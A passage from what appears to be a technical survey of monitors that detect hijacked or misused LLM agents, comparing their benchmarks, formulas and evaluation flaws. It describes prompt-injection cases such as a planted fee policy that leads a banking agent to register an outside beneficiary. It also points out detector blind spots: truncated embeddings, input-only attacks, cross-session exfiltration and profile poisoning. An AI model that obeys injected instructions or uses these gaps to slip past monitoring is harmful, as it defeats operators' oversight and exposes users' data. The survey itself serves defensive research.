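For the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught every unfamiliar sequence with all five models Liu and colleagues tried. Its results on familiar sequences varied much more between models, because the model has to judge whether the conditions match. With DeepSeek-V3, F1 was 0.965 for the clinic and 0.932 for purchasing. The paper's introduction rounds these two scores and swaps them.

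The reported accuracy figures imply a test set of about 300 benign and 300 abnormal traces per agent. On the clinic agent, TraceAegis would have raised about ten false alarms with DeepSeek-V3 (3% of benign traces) and 108 with Gemma (36%). Higher recall sometimes came with more false alarms. GPT-OSS flagged about six benign clinic traces on its own and 23 as part of TraceAegis.

Splitting traces into a hierarchy of units mattered more than the rules. Without the hierarchy, F1 on the clinic agent fell from 0.965 to 0.756 with DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.948 to 0.499 with GPT-OSS, both worse than asking the model directly. Rules written from whole traces mixed up visits to different departments, and in one example a rule left out the oncology visit. With the hierarchy but no rules, F1 fell only to 0.908 and 0.892.

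These scores measure the detection of abnormal work, only part of which involves an attack. A triage tool can recommend the wrong department, for example, without an attacker causing the error. Trace length also partly distinguishes normal from abnormal traces in the benchmark. Benign clinic traces average 4.67 calls, compared with 3.41 for unfamiliar sequences and 6.63 for familiar sequences with broken logic.

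Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities inside a technology company. The company's testers planted a payload in a configuration file, which made the agent write its report before checking its findings or run a script where it should have followed a link. TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 altered sequences. This is a recall of 94.3%, though Liu and colleagues call it accuracy, and they give no false-alarm rate for the company's normal runs. The agent follows a fixed five-stage workflow, so a change of order is much easier to recognise than in an assistant that takes any request.

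### Trajectory Guard: comparing the plan with the task

TraceAegis never receives the user's request, so it can't use the request to distinguish a contract sent to the user's lawyer from one sent to an attacker. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) gives the detector both the task and the trajectory. After two simpler attempts, Advani trained the final system, a neural network, on good trajectories.

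The first attempt turned each step into a sentence embedding, averaged the embeddings and looked for unusual averages. The best of three standard methods reached an F1 of only 0.69. Averaging loses the order of the steps, and one strange step in a run of ten contributes only a tenth of the average.

Advani then trained the embedding model to place each task close to its own trajectory. This raised F1 to about 0.82, but the method still ignored the order of steps. It also transferred badly between trajectories written as ordinary sentences and as structured tool calls.

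The final version has two branches. One converts the task's embedding into a vector of 128 numbers, v_t. The other passes the steps in order through a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that updates a running summary after each step. This branch produces a trajectory vector of the same size, v_s. A second GRU is trained to rebuild the original steps from v_s.

Training minimises

L = L_contrastive + 0.5 × L_reconstruction

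The contrastive part is a triplet loss with a margin of 1. For a task, its own trajectory s⁺ and another task's trajectory s⁻, the standard form is

max(0, d(v_t, v_s⁺) − d(v_t, v_s⁻) + 1)

where d is the distance between two vectors. If the task is 0.4 from its own trajectory and 1.1 from the other, the loss is 0.3, and training continues to push the two distances apart. The reconstruction part is the mean squared error in the rebuilt steps. It should be large when the steps don't follow a pattern that the network has learned. On balanced validation data, F1 was 0.82 with only the contrastive part, 0.75 with only reconstruction and 0.92 with both.

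Advani trained Trajectory Guard on 5,752 good trajectories from Galileo's agent benchmark and the harmless part of AgentAlign. Advani then chose the alarm threshold that gave the best F1 on validation data that included synthetic anomalies, so the method still relied on some abnormal examples. An operator with only clean runs would have to set the threshold another way, for example by accepting false alarms on 1% of them.

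| Test set | Good | Anomalous | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo | 250 | 248 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| AgentAlign | 750 | 588 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| RAS-Eval | 0 | 3,802 | – | 0.86 | – |
| Who&When | 0 | 184 | – | 0.92 | – |

The first two results imply false alarms on roughly one in ten good trajectories from Galileo and one in 25 from AgentAlign. The other two sets, which Advani calls imbalanced, contain no good trajectories. A detector that flagged everything would have a recall of 1.00 on both, so these results mean little without a false-alarm rate for the same kind of agent.

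Speed is a clearer advantage. Trajectory Guard takes 32 milliseconds per trajectory on a modest graphics processor and 161 on an ordinary processor, compared with 557 to 735 for the language models that Advani called over the internet. The most accurate of those models, Gemini Flash 1.5, had a slightly higher F1 on the synthetic data, 0.95 compared with 0.92. Trajectory Guard did worse on longer trajectories, with F1 falling from 0.96 on those with two to five steps to 0.87 on those with 11 or more. Advani attributes this to compressing every trajectory into 128 numbers, regardless of its length.

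Most of the anomalies behind the F1 scores are not attacks. Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three steps that were plausible for the subject but wrong for the task. For example, an agent looking up new music closes the music app and opens a podcast list, and a telecoms agent handling a customer's phone upgrade also checks for tower maintenance. Some inserted steps are dangerous, such as deleting a file at a risky path, but they weren't chosen to serve an attacker's goal or avoid detection. Who&When records ordinary failures in multi-agent systems. Only RAS-Eval is a security benchmark, and the evidence from it is limited to recall.

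### The cost of legitimate novelty

A profile contains what the agent has done, which is usually less than what it may do. With 400 clean training runs, Praetor caused two of 100 harmless test tasks to fail by blocking calls that involved rare tool sequences or small changes in arguments. When Dang increased the number of runs from 500 to 5,000, the failure rate fell to 0.2%, while attack success was 2.6%. For a narrow agent, collecting more clean runs can remove most of these false alarms.

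Agents with more varied work are harder to profile. With 500 training runs, attacks succeeded against Praetor 8.6% of the time on a travel planner and 12.6% on a research agent. These agents' legitimate behaviour varied so much that the automaton had to permit many more moves, including some that an attacker could use.

Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026) measured how *Agent-Sentry* handles new tasks. Its main classifier learns from labelled attacks as well as clean runs. The classifier uses the order of the calls and the source of each argument to allow an action, block it or pass it to a second check. That check compares sensitive values, such as recipients, with a list from benign runs and considers where each value came from. A language model decides the remaining cases, about 3% of actions.

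Agent-Sentry allowed 96.4% of benign runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks on held-out runs from the benchmark built for it. On the original tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, none of which it had seen, it still blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of benign runs. A version with rules in place of the classifier allowed 79.1% of benign runs. Many of the new tasks required the agent to find every sensitive value in untrusted content, for instance by paying a bill using the details in a file. This looks like an injection to a detector trained on tasks where users name the recipient themselves. The results for individual agents are rough because there were only 126 benign runs across seven agents, but the overall drop in benign runs allowed is substantial.

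The paper's abstract gives much better figures for these original tasks, with 95.1% of benign runs allowed and 94.3% of attacks blocked. Sequeira and colleagues got these figures from the rule-based version after fitting it to every run in the test set. When they held some runs back, it allowed 87.1% of benign runs and blocked 93.2% of attacks.

Adding every new value to a list of permitted ones doesn't solve the problem. In AgentDojo's office tasks, the user wants to email a colleague in some runs, and in others the attacker tries to make the agent email the same address. A list can't block the attack without also blocking the legitimate emails. Agent-Sentry instead checks whether the address came from the user or from something the agent read. However, it relies on the agent to report the source and then checks that report against the text, so a hijacked agent can still supply misleading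 evidence.

### How a profile ages

Even a complete profile goes out of date when an agent's tools change. Dang simulated this by randomly replacing 20% of an agent's tools. With the old profile, the failure rate on harmless tasks rose from 2.0% to 24.0%. It fell to 3.8% after people approved 350 new sequences and Praetor added them to its automaton. Dang estimates the work at 8.75 hours, or 90 seconds per sequence, which gives a reviewer little time to notice a wrong recipient in an otherwise ordinary run.

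A change of model can alter an agent's behaviour even if its tools stay the same. Sendmail's normal behaviour could also change when an administrator installed a new version, but the installation gave a date to investigate. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that model providers can update a model's weights and safety policies without changing its address. The operator may therefore not know that anything has changed. *Recursive Governance* (2026) warns that an old baseline may then cause false alarms or a false sense of coverage. It proposes suspending the agent after each new model version until a new baseline is built. This cautious rule only helps if the operator learns of the new version.

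Operators can look for unannounced changes by giving the agent the same saved requests at regular intervals. *RADE* (2026) defines the drift between versions t and t+1 as

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

where g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t produces for request x, such as answering, refusing or carrying out an action. If 12 of 200 saved requests lead to a different type of outcome, D is 0.06, and someone can inspect those 12. The measure misses changes within a type. If the email assistant still sends a reply but now copies in a colleague, D stays at zero although the profile of normal recipients is out of date. Parts of the detector can change as well. A new embedding model makes Praetor's stored text vectors useless, so the operator has to build them again from the original runs.

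Each update also gives an attacker a chance to make an attack look normal. If a detector learns from live traffic, an attacker could feed the agent slightly malicious inputs until the profile accepts the resulting behaviour. Dang therefore recommends collecting clean runs in an isolated test environment with prompts written for the purpose. This is safer, but the runs will miss some of what real users ask for, so the detector will raise more false alarms on legitimate requests. Praetor discards rare states, which may remove a single hijacked run from the training data but not an attack that succeeds repeatedly. In TraceAegis, new traces can add relationships between tools but never remove them, so a mistake in the clean data or a workflow the company has abandoned stays in the profile until someone rebuilds it without those traces.

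## Training a classifier on labelled attacks and misuse

A supervised classifier learns from runs labelled as harmless or attacked, so it can learn which departures from past work matter, whereas a profile of clean runs treats them all alike. However, it needs labelled attacks, and it may learn the quirks of those attacks instead of general patterns.

*MCPShield* (Zavrak, 2026), which has also appeared as *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, tests this approach on agents' tool calls. The agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an agent call tools on outside servers in a common format. The detector receives the tool names, arguments and responses of a session, but not the agent's reasoning. Because it runs only after a session has finished, it can audit the session but can't block a call.

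### From a session to a graph

Each tool call becomes a node in a session graph, and Zavrak tries two ways of describing a node.

The metadata version contains the tool's name, the length of its response and a hash of its arguments. The hash is a number that a standard function calculates from the arguments' text. Changing one letter of an address gives an unrelated number, so a classifier can use the hash to recognise arguments from its training data, but not to tell whether new arguments are similar to those.

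The content version consists of two sentence embeddings of 384 numbers each, one for the arguments and one for the response. Each embedding covers only the first 512 characters of its text, so an instruction planted further down a long email would not reach the classifier.

An order edge joins each call to the next one. A data-flow edge joins a call to any later call that seems to reuse its response, which means that one of these conditions holds:

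1. The first 50 characters of the response appear in the later call's arguments.
2. One of the first five words of the response appears there and is longer than four characters.

Zavrak skips responses of more than 1,000 characters to avoid chance matches. The rules suit tools that return a short identifier or a file path. In the hijacked email run, they would probably miss the most important link, because the attacker's address comes partway through the supplier's message.

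A graph neural network (GNN) then updates each node using its neighbours. In GraphSAGE, one of three GNNs in the study, a standard round of this message passing is

new hᵢ = σ(W₁hᵢ + W₂ × mean of hⱼ over the neighbours of i)

where hᵢ is the list of numbers that describes node i, and the network learns the weights W₁ and W₂ in training. Zavrak's choice of σ leaves positive values unchanged.

Suppose each node in the hijacked email run has one number that measures how much its text resembles an instruction. Only `read_email` starts above zero, both weights are 0.5, and the graph has only order edges.

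| Call | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_inbox` | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| `read_email` | 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| `search_files` | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| `send_email` | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| `summarise` | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After two rounds, the number for `send_email` reflects an email the agent read two steps earlier. Zavrak's networks stop after two rounds, so no information from `read_email` reaches `summarise`, which is three steps away. A data-flow edge between distant calls would shorten the path between them.

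Sessions vary in length, so the network next pools the nodes by taking the mean and maximum of each number across the session. In the example, these are 0.25 and 0.50. A small neural network then uses these to classify the session as benign or attacked.

Zavrak also pools the original embeddings without message passing to test whether the edges help. The resulting 1,536 numbers per session go either to a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) or to a standard classifier such as XGBoost. XGBoost adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. None of these classifiers receives information about the order of the calls.

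### Content matters more than the graph

The main dataset is RAS-Eval, which Advani used only to measure recall. Zavrak takes 605 benign and 3,797 attacked sessions from it, covering 80 tasks in areas such as calendars, files and databases. The attacker alters a tool's input, its output or, in 82% of attacks, both. Every attack session with at least one tool call is labelled as attacked, whether or not the attack succeeded.

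The split is task-disjoint, meaning that no task appears in both the training and test sets. The AUROC figures are averages over three runs.

| Node description | Classifier | Uses edges | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | GraphSAGE | Yes | 0.640 |
| Content | GAT, another GNN | Yes | 0.891 |
| Content | Linear support vector machine | No | 0.891 |
| Content | MLP | No | 0.896 |
| Content | GCN, another GNN | Yes | 0.902 |
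| Content | GraphSAGE | Yes | 0.917 |
| Content | Logistic regression | No | 0.917 |
| Content | Random forest | No | 0.974 |
| Content | XGBoost | No | 0.975 |

Replacing metadata with content raised GraphSAGE's score by 0.277, far more than any change of network did. The metadata score varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.106. A GAT using metadata reached 0.898 with a random split, which let the same tasks appear in both the training and test sets. XGBoost flagged 93% of attacks and 7% of benign sessions, while GraphSAGE flagged 77% of attacks and 11% of benign sessions.

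Metadata is weak here partly because the attacks usually change what a call contains, not which tool the agent calls. Hijacks in the AgentDrift benchmark can add calls, so tool names are more useful there. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* reports that a logistic regression using only the number of calls to each tool reached an AUROC of 0.777 on AgentDrift's ordinary split and 0.788 on unseen tasks. The unseen tasks involved no unfamiliar tools, because all tasks in an AgentDrift domain share one set.

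The content scores on RAS-Eval may also be too high because every attack targeted a single model, glm-4-flash, while eight models produced the benign sessions. A classifier could therefore score higher by recognising glm-4-flash's writing style. Zavrak found that metadata could not identify glm-4-flash in benign sessions (AUROC 0.41), but did not report the same check for the embeddings. The dataset has too few benign glm-4-flash sessions to test the detector on that model alone.

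### Which attacks the classifier misses

For one of the three runs, Zavrak breaks down GraphSAGE's recall by what the attacker changed.

| Attacker changed | Attacks flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | 458 of 527 | 0.869 |
| Outputs only | 63 of 77 | 0.818 |
| Inputs only | 21 of 57 | 0.368 |

An attack that changes only inputs might replace one file path or document number with another, which barely changes the embedding of the arguments. The same would happen in the supplier-reply task if an injection changed only the recipient, because the embedding combines the new address with everything else in the call. Agent-Sentry checks the address directly by tracing where it came from.

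Results were also much weaker on ATBench, a collection of curated agent runs from which Zavrak could use 502 benign and 497 attacked sessions. GraphSAGE's AUROC fell to 0.762, and the best classifier, a random forest, reached 0.784. GraphSAGE caught 64% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 26% of benign sessions. Zavrak attributes the weaker results to subtler attacks and shorter sessions, typically with only two or three tool calls. There are also 2,084 tools across fewer than 1,000 sessions, so a classifier has few examples of each tool.

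Scores rose again, to 0.971 for GraphSAGE and 0.986 for XGBoost, when Zavrak combined both datasets and added 832 benign sessions from a third source. That source contained no attacks, so a classifier could score well on its sessions by recognising where they came from. Zavrak therefore doesn't treat the higher scores as evidence that pooling benign data improves detection.

### What the comparison says about graphs

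Message passing added little on RAS-Eval. GraphSAGE beat the MLP by 0.021, about the size of the variation between runs, and GAT did slightly worse than the MLP. The tree-based classifiers, which use no edges, beat all three GNNs. For attacks like these, an operator who can log arguments and responses should try XGBoost on pooled embeddings before building a graph.

The result doesn't rule out that graphs help detect other kinds of attack. When an attacker falsifies a tool's response, the evidence is in the text of one call, so edges can add little. Most ATBench sessions are also too short to have much structure. The data-flow rules check only whether the start of a response is reused, and the edges have no direction, which matters for detecting whether untrusted text influenced a later payment or email. Zavrak also didn't give XGBoost any features from the graph, so the study compares different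 classifiers more than it isolates the value of the edges.

AgentDrift provides some evidence that the order of tool calls can help. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* compares two detectors that share ten summary features, such as the length of the run. A logistic regression that also received tool counts had an AUROC of 0.879, while a gated recurrent unit that also received the tool names in order had an AUROC of 0.936. Order may not explain the whole difference, because the gated recurrent unit can also fit more complicated patterns.

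### Can clean runs replace labels?

Labelled attacks are scarce, so Zavrak tested whether a network could learn most of what it needs from benign sessions. The method makes two altered copies of each session graph by randomly hiding 20% of the node features and dropping 20% of the edges. It trains the network to place copies of the same session close together and copies of different sessions far apart. Training then continues on labelled sessions.

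This pre-training didn't help. With 10% of the RAS-Eval labels, the pre-trained network had an AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.800 for the same kind of network trained on labels alone. With all the labels, the scores were 0.939 and 0.944, respectively. With the smallest set of ATBench labels, the pre-trained network scored higher, 0.530 to 0.508, but both scores are close to chance.

Random changes may simply teach the wrong lesson, since dropping an edge at random seldom produces anything like an attack. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Skynet*, design the changes more carefully. Skynet's graphs contain plans, tool calls, messages between agents and system events. For each benign run, the method makes harmless variants, for instance by reordering independent steps, and damaged variants that each break one rule of normal work:

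- Agents keep to their roles.
- Information comes from the expected sources.
- Steps that depend on each other stay connected.
- Retries and loops remain limited.

Skynet trains two GNNs to place a run near its harmless variants and far from the damaged ones. One uses the content of the steps, such as the tool and the agent's role, and the other uses the shape of the graph. It joins their outputs into a vector z and sorts the benign runs into 150 clusters with centres c₁ to c₁₅₀. The score of a new run is its squared distance from the nearest centre:

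S = minₖ ‖z − cₖ‖²

Zhang and colleagues set the alarm threshold from benign training runs alone, aiming for false alarms on fewer than 1% of them.

Skynet flagged all 111 anomalous runs from Agent-SafetyBench, all 200 from AgentErrorBench and 82.7% of the 497 from ATBench. It wrongly flagged five of 562 benign runs. On ATBench it caught 95% of direct injections (37 of 39) but 74% of indirect ones (57 of 77). Zhang and colleagues note that the runs it misses most often closely resemble benign work.

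These results look far better than Zavrak's on ATBench, but they come from an easier test. All of Skynet's benign runs come from ETO, a collection of runs in simulated households, science experiments and online shops. The anomalous runs come from other datasets, and only AgentErrorBench shares some of ETO's settings, so a detector can do well by separating ETO runs from the rest. ATBench has about 500 safe runs of its own, which Zavrak used but Zhang and colleagues did not. F-GAE, a general-purpose graph detector, caught slightly more of the ATBench anomalies than Skynet (84.3%), with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. This also suggests that the two sources are easy to tell apart.

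The evidence that graph shape improves Skynet's detection is similarly weak. Removing the GNN that processes shape lowered recall on the combined data from 94.8% to 90.6% and added one false alarm. But the complete system's recall differed by more than that between experiments, at 89.4% in the main one and 94.8% in this one.

### Two classifiers trained on OpenTelemetry records

Del Rosario (2026), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, fine-tuned a language model with eight billion parameters. The training data combined 45,825 examples from public datasets with 35,026 synthetic OpenTelemetry traces written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zavrak cites this as one of two earlier studies that classify agent runs recorded with OpenTelemetry, and describes it as having a 66.7% false-alarm rate on benign data. Zavrak's comparison table incorrectly lists the detector as XGBoost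 or a random forest.

Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on 70 multiple-choice security questions from 43% to 74%. Del Rosario then had the model label 30 traces as benign, suspicious or malicious.

| Actual label | Model answered "benign" | "Suspicious" | "Malicious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Malicious | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The 66.7% false-alarm rate counts only "malicious" verdicts as alarms. By that measure, the model flagged benign traces slightly more often than malicious ones (60%). If "suspicious" verdicts also count, it flagged every trace. With only 15 benign traces, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 88%, but the results show no sign that the model could separate the two classes. The model's ability to answer security questions well evidently didn't carry over to reading traces.

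The mistakes involved ordinary work. When a workflow queried a database, made a PDF and emailed it, the model called this "data exfiltration". It also treated a routine software release as an attempt to gain extra permissions. Del Rosario blames a shortage of benign workflows in the training data and found that rewriting the prompt didn't fix the problem. The paper estimates that 90% of the data focused on attacks. This seems too high, because 18% of the examples came from datasets about helpful answers. But those examples wouldn't teach the model what a harmless series of tool calls looks like.

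The other study, *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), does use XGBoost. It describes each run with 16 features, including its length, its duration, the number of different tools and the amount of text the model processed. Accuracy was 98.0% on runs of a stock-market assistant and 94.8% on runs of a research assistant. For the stock-market assistant, XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 anomalies in the test set and, judging by its precision, raised one false alarm.

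Pathak and colleagues labelled a run anomalous if it contained an error, left the path that an expert expected, or called any agent or tool more than once, so an anomaly didn't have to involve an attack. The rule about repeated calls makes part of the task almost circular. The number of steps and the number of different steps were among the most useful features, and a run must contain a repeat if the first number is larger than the second. The rule would also label a run anomalous if an email assistant used the same tool to read two messages.

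In the error analysis, the anomalies that XGBoost missed tended to be short runs that took a wrong path without repeating a step or causing an error. A hijacked assistant that sends one extra email and then finishes its summary would produce a similar run.

### When the user is the attacker

A misused agent may never depart from its task, so misuse gives a classifier fewer signs to detect than an injection does. Jailbreaks, in which the user words a request to get around the model's safety rules, were among the hardest attacks to detect on Zavrak's combined data.

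A user can also spread a harmful request over several turns. Suppose an employee asks the email assistant to summarise recent supplier messages, then to open the latest contract, then to send it to a competitor's address. Each request is ordinary, and the assistant carries out all of them correctly. Banks face a similar problem with card fraud, where a single purchase may look normal but a series of purchases does not.

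Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns*, borrow the banks' approach. Their detector runs after the model proposes an action and before the agent carries it out. At turn t it calculates a risk score from everything so far:

rₜ = f(g(S₁:ₜ))

Here S₁:ₜ is the conversation and the agent's actions up to turn t, g converts them into 42 features, and f is an XGBoost classifier. The system allows the action if the score is low and blocks it if the score is high. For scores in between, it can disable risky tools, ask for confirmation or send the case for closer checks.

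| Feature group | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | 11 | Length, suspicious keywords, attempts to override instructions |
| Session so far | 8 | Retries, denied actions, changes of subject |
| Proposed tool | 6 | Which tool it is, and whether it fits the request |
| Context | 6 | Untrusted content, sensitive files |
| Fraud signals | 11 | Rising risk, bursts of risky actions, new recipients |

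In the employee's session, the agent opens the contract at turn 2 and proposes the email at turn 3. If both tools count as high-risk, two of the last three actions are risky, so the burst feature is 0.67. The gap between reading a sensitive file and sending data outside is one turn, and the competitor's address is new. Together, these features can lead the classifier to stop the email, even though no single prompt was suspicious. Sending the contract to a lawyer for the first time would produce the same values, so the classifier could stop that email too.

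Yu and colleagues generated 12,000 conversations from templates because they found no public benchmark of labelled multi-turn attacks. The test set had 1,200 benign and 1,200 adversarial conversations. The baselines were keyword rules and two classifiers that used text embeddings from Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model.

| Detector | Recall | Attack conversations stopped | Time per check |
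|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 0.25 | 68% | 0.4 ms |
| Embedding of the current turn | 0.15 | 15% | 43.0 ms |
| Embedding of the last three turns | 0.55 | 77% | 43.1 ms |
| XGBoost with 42 features | 0.66 | 92% | 4.6 ms |

Recall is lower than the share of conversations stopped because recall counts every turn of an attack, including early turns in which nothing suspicious has happened yet, while stopping a conversation only requires an alarm before the harmful action. The detector runs on one processor thread, while the embedding methods used a graphics card, so checking every action seems practical. XGBoost's alarms had a precision of 0.90, compared with 0.99 or more for the other methods. Yu and colleagues do not report how many benign conversations it interrupted, which an operator would need to know before letting it block anything.

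The detection rate is also high in large part because the test used four attack templates that the fraud features closely match.

| Attack template | Turns | What happens | Matching feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split exfiltration | 2 | The agent reads a sensitive file, then emails it outside | Gap between the read and the send |
| Context laundering | 4 | Harmless web requests come before the same read and send | The same gap |
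| Privilege drift | 4 | The agent moves steadily from low-risk to high-risk tools | Flag for steadily rising risk |
| Staged burst | 3 | Several sensitive reads come before one send | Share of recent actions that are risky |

The fraud features alone stopped 87% of attacks, compared with 94% for all 42 features in the same experiment. Removing the fraud features from the full set cut the figure to 76%, the largest drop for any group. These results confirm that the fraud features detect the patterns they were designed for, but give much less reason to expect them to catch a misuser who behaves differently. Removing the session features lowered F1 further (to 0.65) than removing the fraud features did (to 0.68), so the importance of the fraud features also depends on the measure.

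The test doesn't separate misuse from injection. It labels a conversation by whether it ends in an unsafe action, such as sending a sensitive contract outside the company, regardless of whether an employee requested the action or a supplier's email injected the instruction. This is reasonable for blocking dangerous actions, because the contract would leave the company in both cases. After an alarm, however, the operator needs to know whether to investigate the employee or the email, and a risk score doesn't identify the source of the instruction.

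The read-and-send feature works only within one session, so an employee could also evade it by having the assistant copy the contract into an innocently named file in one session and email that file in a later one. Payment-fraud systems connect such events through account histories, devices and login times. The synthetic conversations contain none of this information, so the experiment can't show how well the approach would work across sessions.

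## Finding the step where an injection took hold

When a detector flags a whole run with a single risk score, the operator still has to work out what happened in it. In the hijacked email run, the operator must find out what the assistant did for the attacker and undo what they can, while leaving the legitimate work alone. They must also find the supplier's message so that the assistant doesn't read and obey it again.

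*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) describes a detector that labels every step of a run and decides whether to raise an alarm. Most other systems give the operator less information. For instance, TrajAD marks a single wrong step, and StepGuard classifies each action as safe or unsafe without locating the instruction that led to it.

### A label for every step

DriftNet learns from the AgentDrift benchmark, in which each of 71,024 steps has one of four labels.

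| Label | Meaning | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Benign (B) | The action serves the user's task | 51,639 |
| Injection point (I) | The observation contains an instruction that the agent goes on to follow | 5,536 |
| Hijacked (H) | The action serves the planted instruction | 12,349 |
| Failed injection (F) | The observation contains an instruction that the agent refuses | 1,500 |

The injection point has its own label because the agent has done nothing wrong yet. The labels for the hijacked email run would be B, I, H, H, B.

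The steps belong to 12,536 synthetic trajectories, which cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records.

| Kind of trajectory | Number | Order of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 4,000 | B throughout |
| Hard negative | 1,500 | B throughout |
| Resisted injection | 1,500 | B steps, F, B steps |
| Full hijack | 3,136 | B steps, I, then H to the end |
| Partial hijack | 1,500 | B steps, I, one or two H, B steps |
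| Delayed execution | 900 | B steps, I, B steps, one H, B steps |

In a partial hijack, the agent notices its mistake after one or two steps and returns to the user's task. In a delayed execution, it reads the injected instruction, keeps working, and later takes one action for the attacker. The hard negatives contain alarming but legitimate text. In one, a colleague's email asks the reader to forward a document to an audit address at the user's own company.

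### How the trajectories were written and checked

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open language model, wrote each trajectory in AgentDrift in one go, including the agent's thoughts, the tools' replies and the labels. No agent or tool actually ran. The prompt specified which kind of trajectory to write and how to label it. An early version described the labels loosely, and fewer than one in ten attacked trajectories were labeled correctly, so Pinjari and Saint-Germain rewrote it with explicit rules.

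A program then checked the form of each of the 15,900 candidates and rejected 3,364, most because the agent called a tool that didn't exist in its domain. The program could confirm that the labels came in a permitted order, but not that a step labelled as hijacked served the attacker.

To check the trajectories, Pinjari and Saint-Germain first tried a language-model judge, using the same Llama model with a checklist for each kind of trajectory. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives because they looked suspicious, the mistake that hard negatives are meant to expose. It also rejected 96% of the full hijacks, often for label errors that the program had already ruled out. They ignored these verdicts when assembling the benchmark. They read 1,200 trajectories by hand, 200 from each of the six kinds, and found the labels correct in 99.6%.

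### How DriftNet labels a run

DriftNet reads a log in four stages:

1. It writes each step as a line of text containing the tool, the thought, the arguments and the observation. An existing sentence-embedding model turns this line into 768 numbers. The embedding model is frozen, meaning that training doesn't change it.
2. It adds four numbers based on the arguments alone. They record whether the arguments contain an email address, whether any address lies outside the domains of the user and the user's contacts, a fractional value for such outside addresses, and whether there is a link to an outside site.
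3. A small Transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models, combines information from all the steps.
4. Two output heads use the result. One averages the steps and gives the probability that the agent obeyed an injection. The other gives each step a probability for each of the four labels.

The Transformer's main operation is attention, which replaces the vector for step t with a weighted sum over every step j:

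new hₜ = Σⱼ aₜⱼ vⱼ, where aₜⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qₜ · kⱼ / √64)

During training, the network learns how to calculate the vectors q, k and v from the steps. The softmax function makes the weights for each step add up to 1. With attention, `send_email` can draw directly on `read_email`, however many calls lie between them, whereas Zavrak's graph networks could pass information only two links along. A step can also draw on later steps, which DriftNet needs because the same planted text counts as an injection point if the agent later obeys it and as a failed injection if the agent refuses.

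Both heads train together on

L = L_trajectory + λ L_step, with λ = 1

Each part of the loss is a weighted cross-entropy: −ln p multiplied by a class weight, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. The step weights are 0.08 for benign, 0.34 for hijacked, 0.76 for injection points and 2.81 for failed injections. For the same p, a failed injection therefore adds about 35 times as much to the loss as a benign step. Without such weights, failed injections could have little effect on training, because they make up only 2.1% of steps.

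The trained part of DriftNet has about 1.8 million parameters, so it takes little compute to run. It needs only the log and a list of the user's contacts.

### The loan fee

Pinjari and Saint-Germain's example input is a run in which a user asks a banking agent to apply for a $10,000 loan and check the fees.

| Step | Tool | Label | Four added numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `check_credit_score` | Benign | Not given |
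| 2 | `get_balance` | Benign | Not given |
| 3 | `get_fees` | Injection point | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4 | `add_beneficiary` | Hijacked | 1, 1, 0.33, 0 |

At step 3, the tool's output lists a $500 fee, followed by a supposed policy that all loan applicants must send sensitive information to an address at `usbank-external.com`. The user's contacts all have addresses at `usbank.com`. The agent treats the policy as genuine and registers the outside address as a payment beneficiary.

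The added numbers stay at zero at step 3 because the agent's arguments contain only the loan amount. Only the embedding shows any sign of the planted policy. At step 4, the outside address appears in the arguments and the numbers change. With these labels, an operator would know to remove the beneficiary and find out how the false policy got into the fee lookup.

In this example, the planted text asks for information, but the agent adds a beneficiary because AgentDrift's banking agent has no tool for sending messages. The Llama model kept trying to use one anyway, and the checking program rejected 2,160 of its 2,416 attempts at a full hijack in banking. This run is part of DriftNet's training data, so it doesn't show how well DriftNet handles a new attack.

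### The test run

Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained DriftNet on 9,081 trajectories. They compared 20 configurations on a separate validation set, where F1 ranged from 0.983 to 0.993, then tested the best one a single time on 1,722 test trajectories. No task template appeared in both training and test data.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Agent obeyed an injection | 763 | 12 |
| Agent did not | 14 | 933 |

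DriftNet had a precision of 0.982, a recall of 0.985 and an F1 of 0.983 on a test set where 45% of runs are attacks. It flagged none of the 218 resisted injections, six of the 204 hard negatives and eight of the 525 benign runs.

Two further measures cover localisation, the task of finding the right steps. Exact match is the share of attacked runs in which DriftNet marks the injection point and no other step as the entry. For the hijacked steps, the measure is intersection over union (IoU):

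IoU = steps in both the predicted and true sets / steps in either set

Suppose a detector marks `send_email` and `summarise` as hijacked in the email run, when the true steps are `search_files` and `send_email`. The two sets contain three distinct steps and share one, so IoU is 0.33. DriftNet found the exact entry point in 98.7% of attacks and had an average IoU of 0.979.

The surface baseline is a logistic regression trained on the same runs. Its six features include the number of outside recipients, the number of calls to tools that send or change something, and matches with a list of 26 suspicious terms.

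| Pattern | Attacks | Baseline recall | DriftNet recall | DriftNet exact entry point | DriftNet IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
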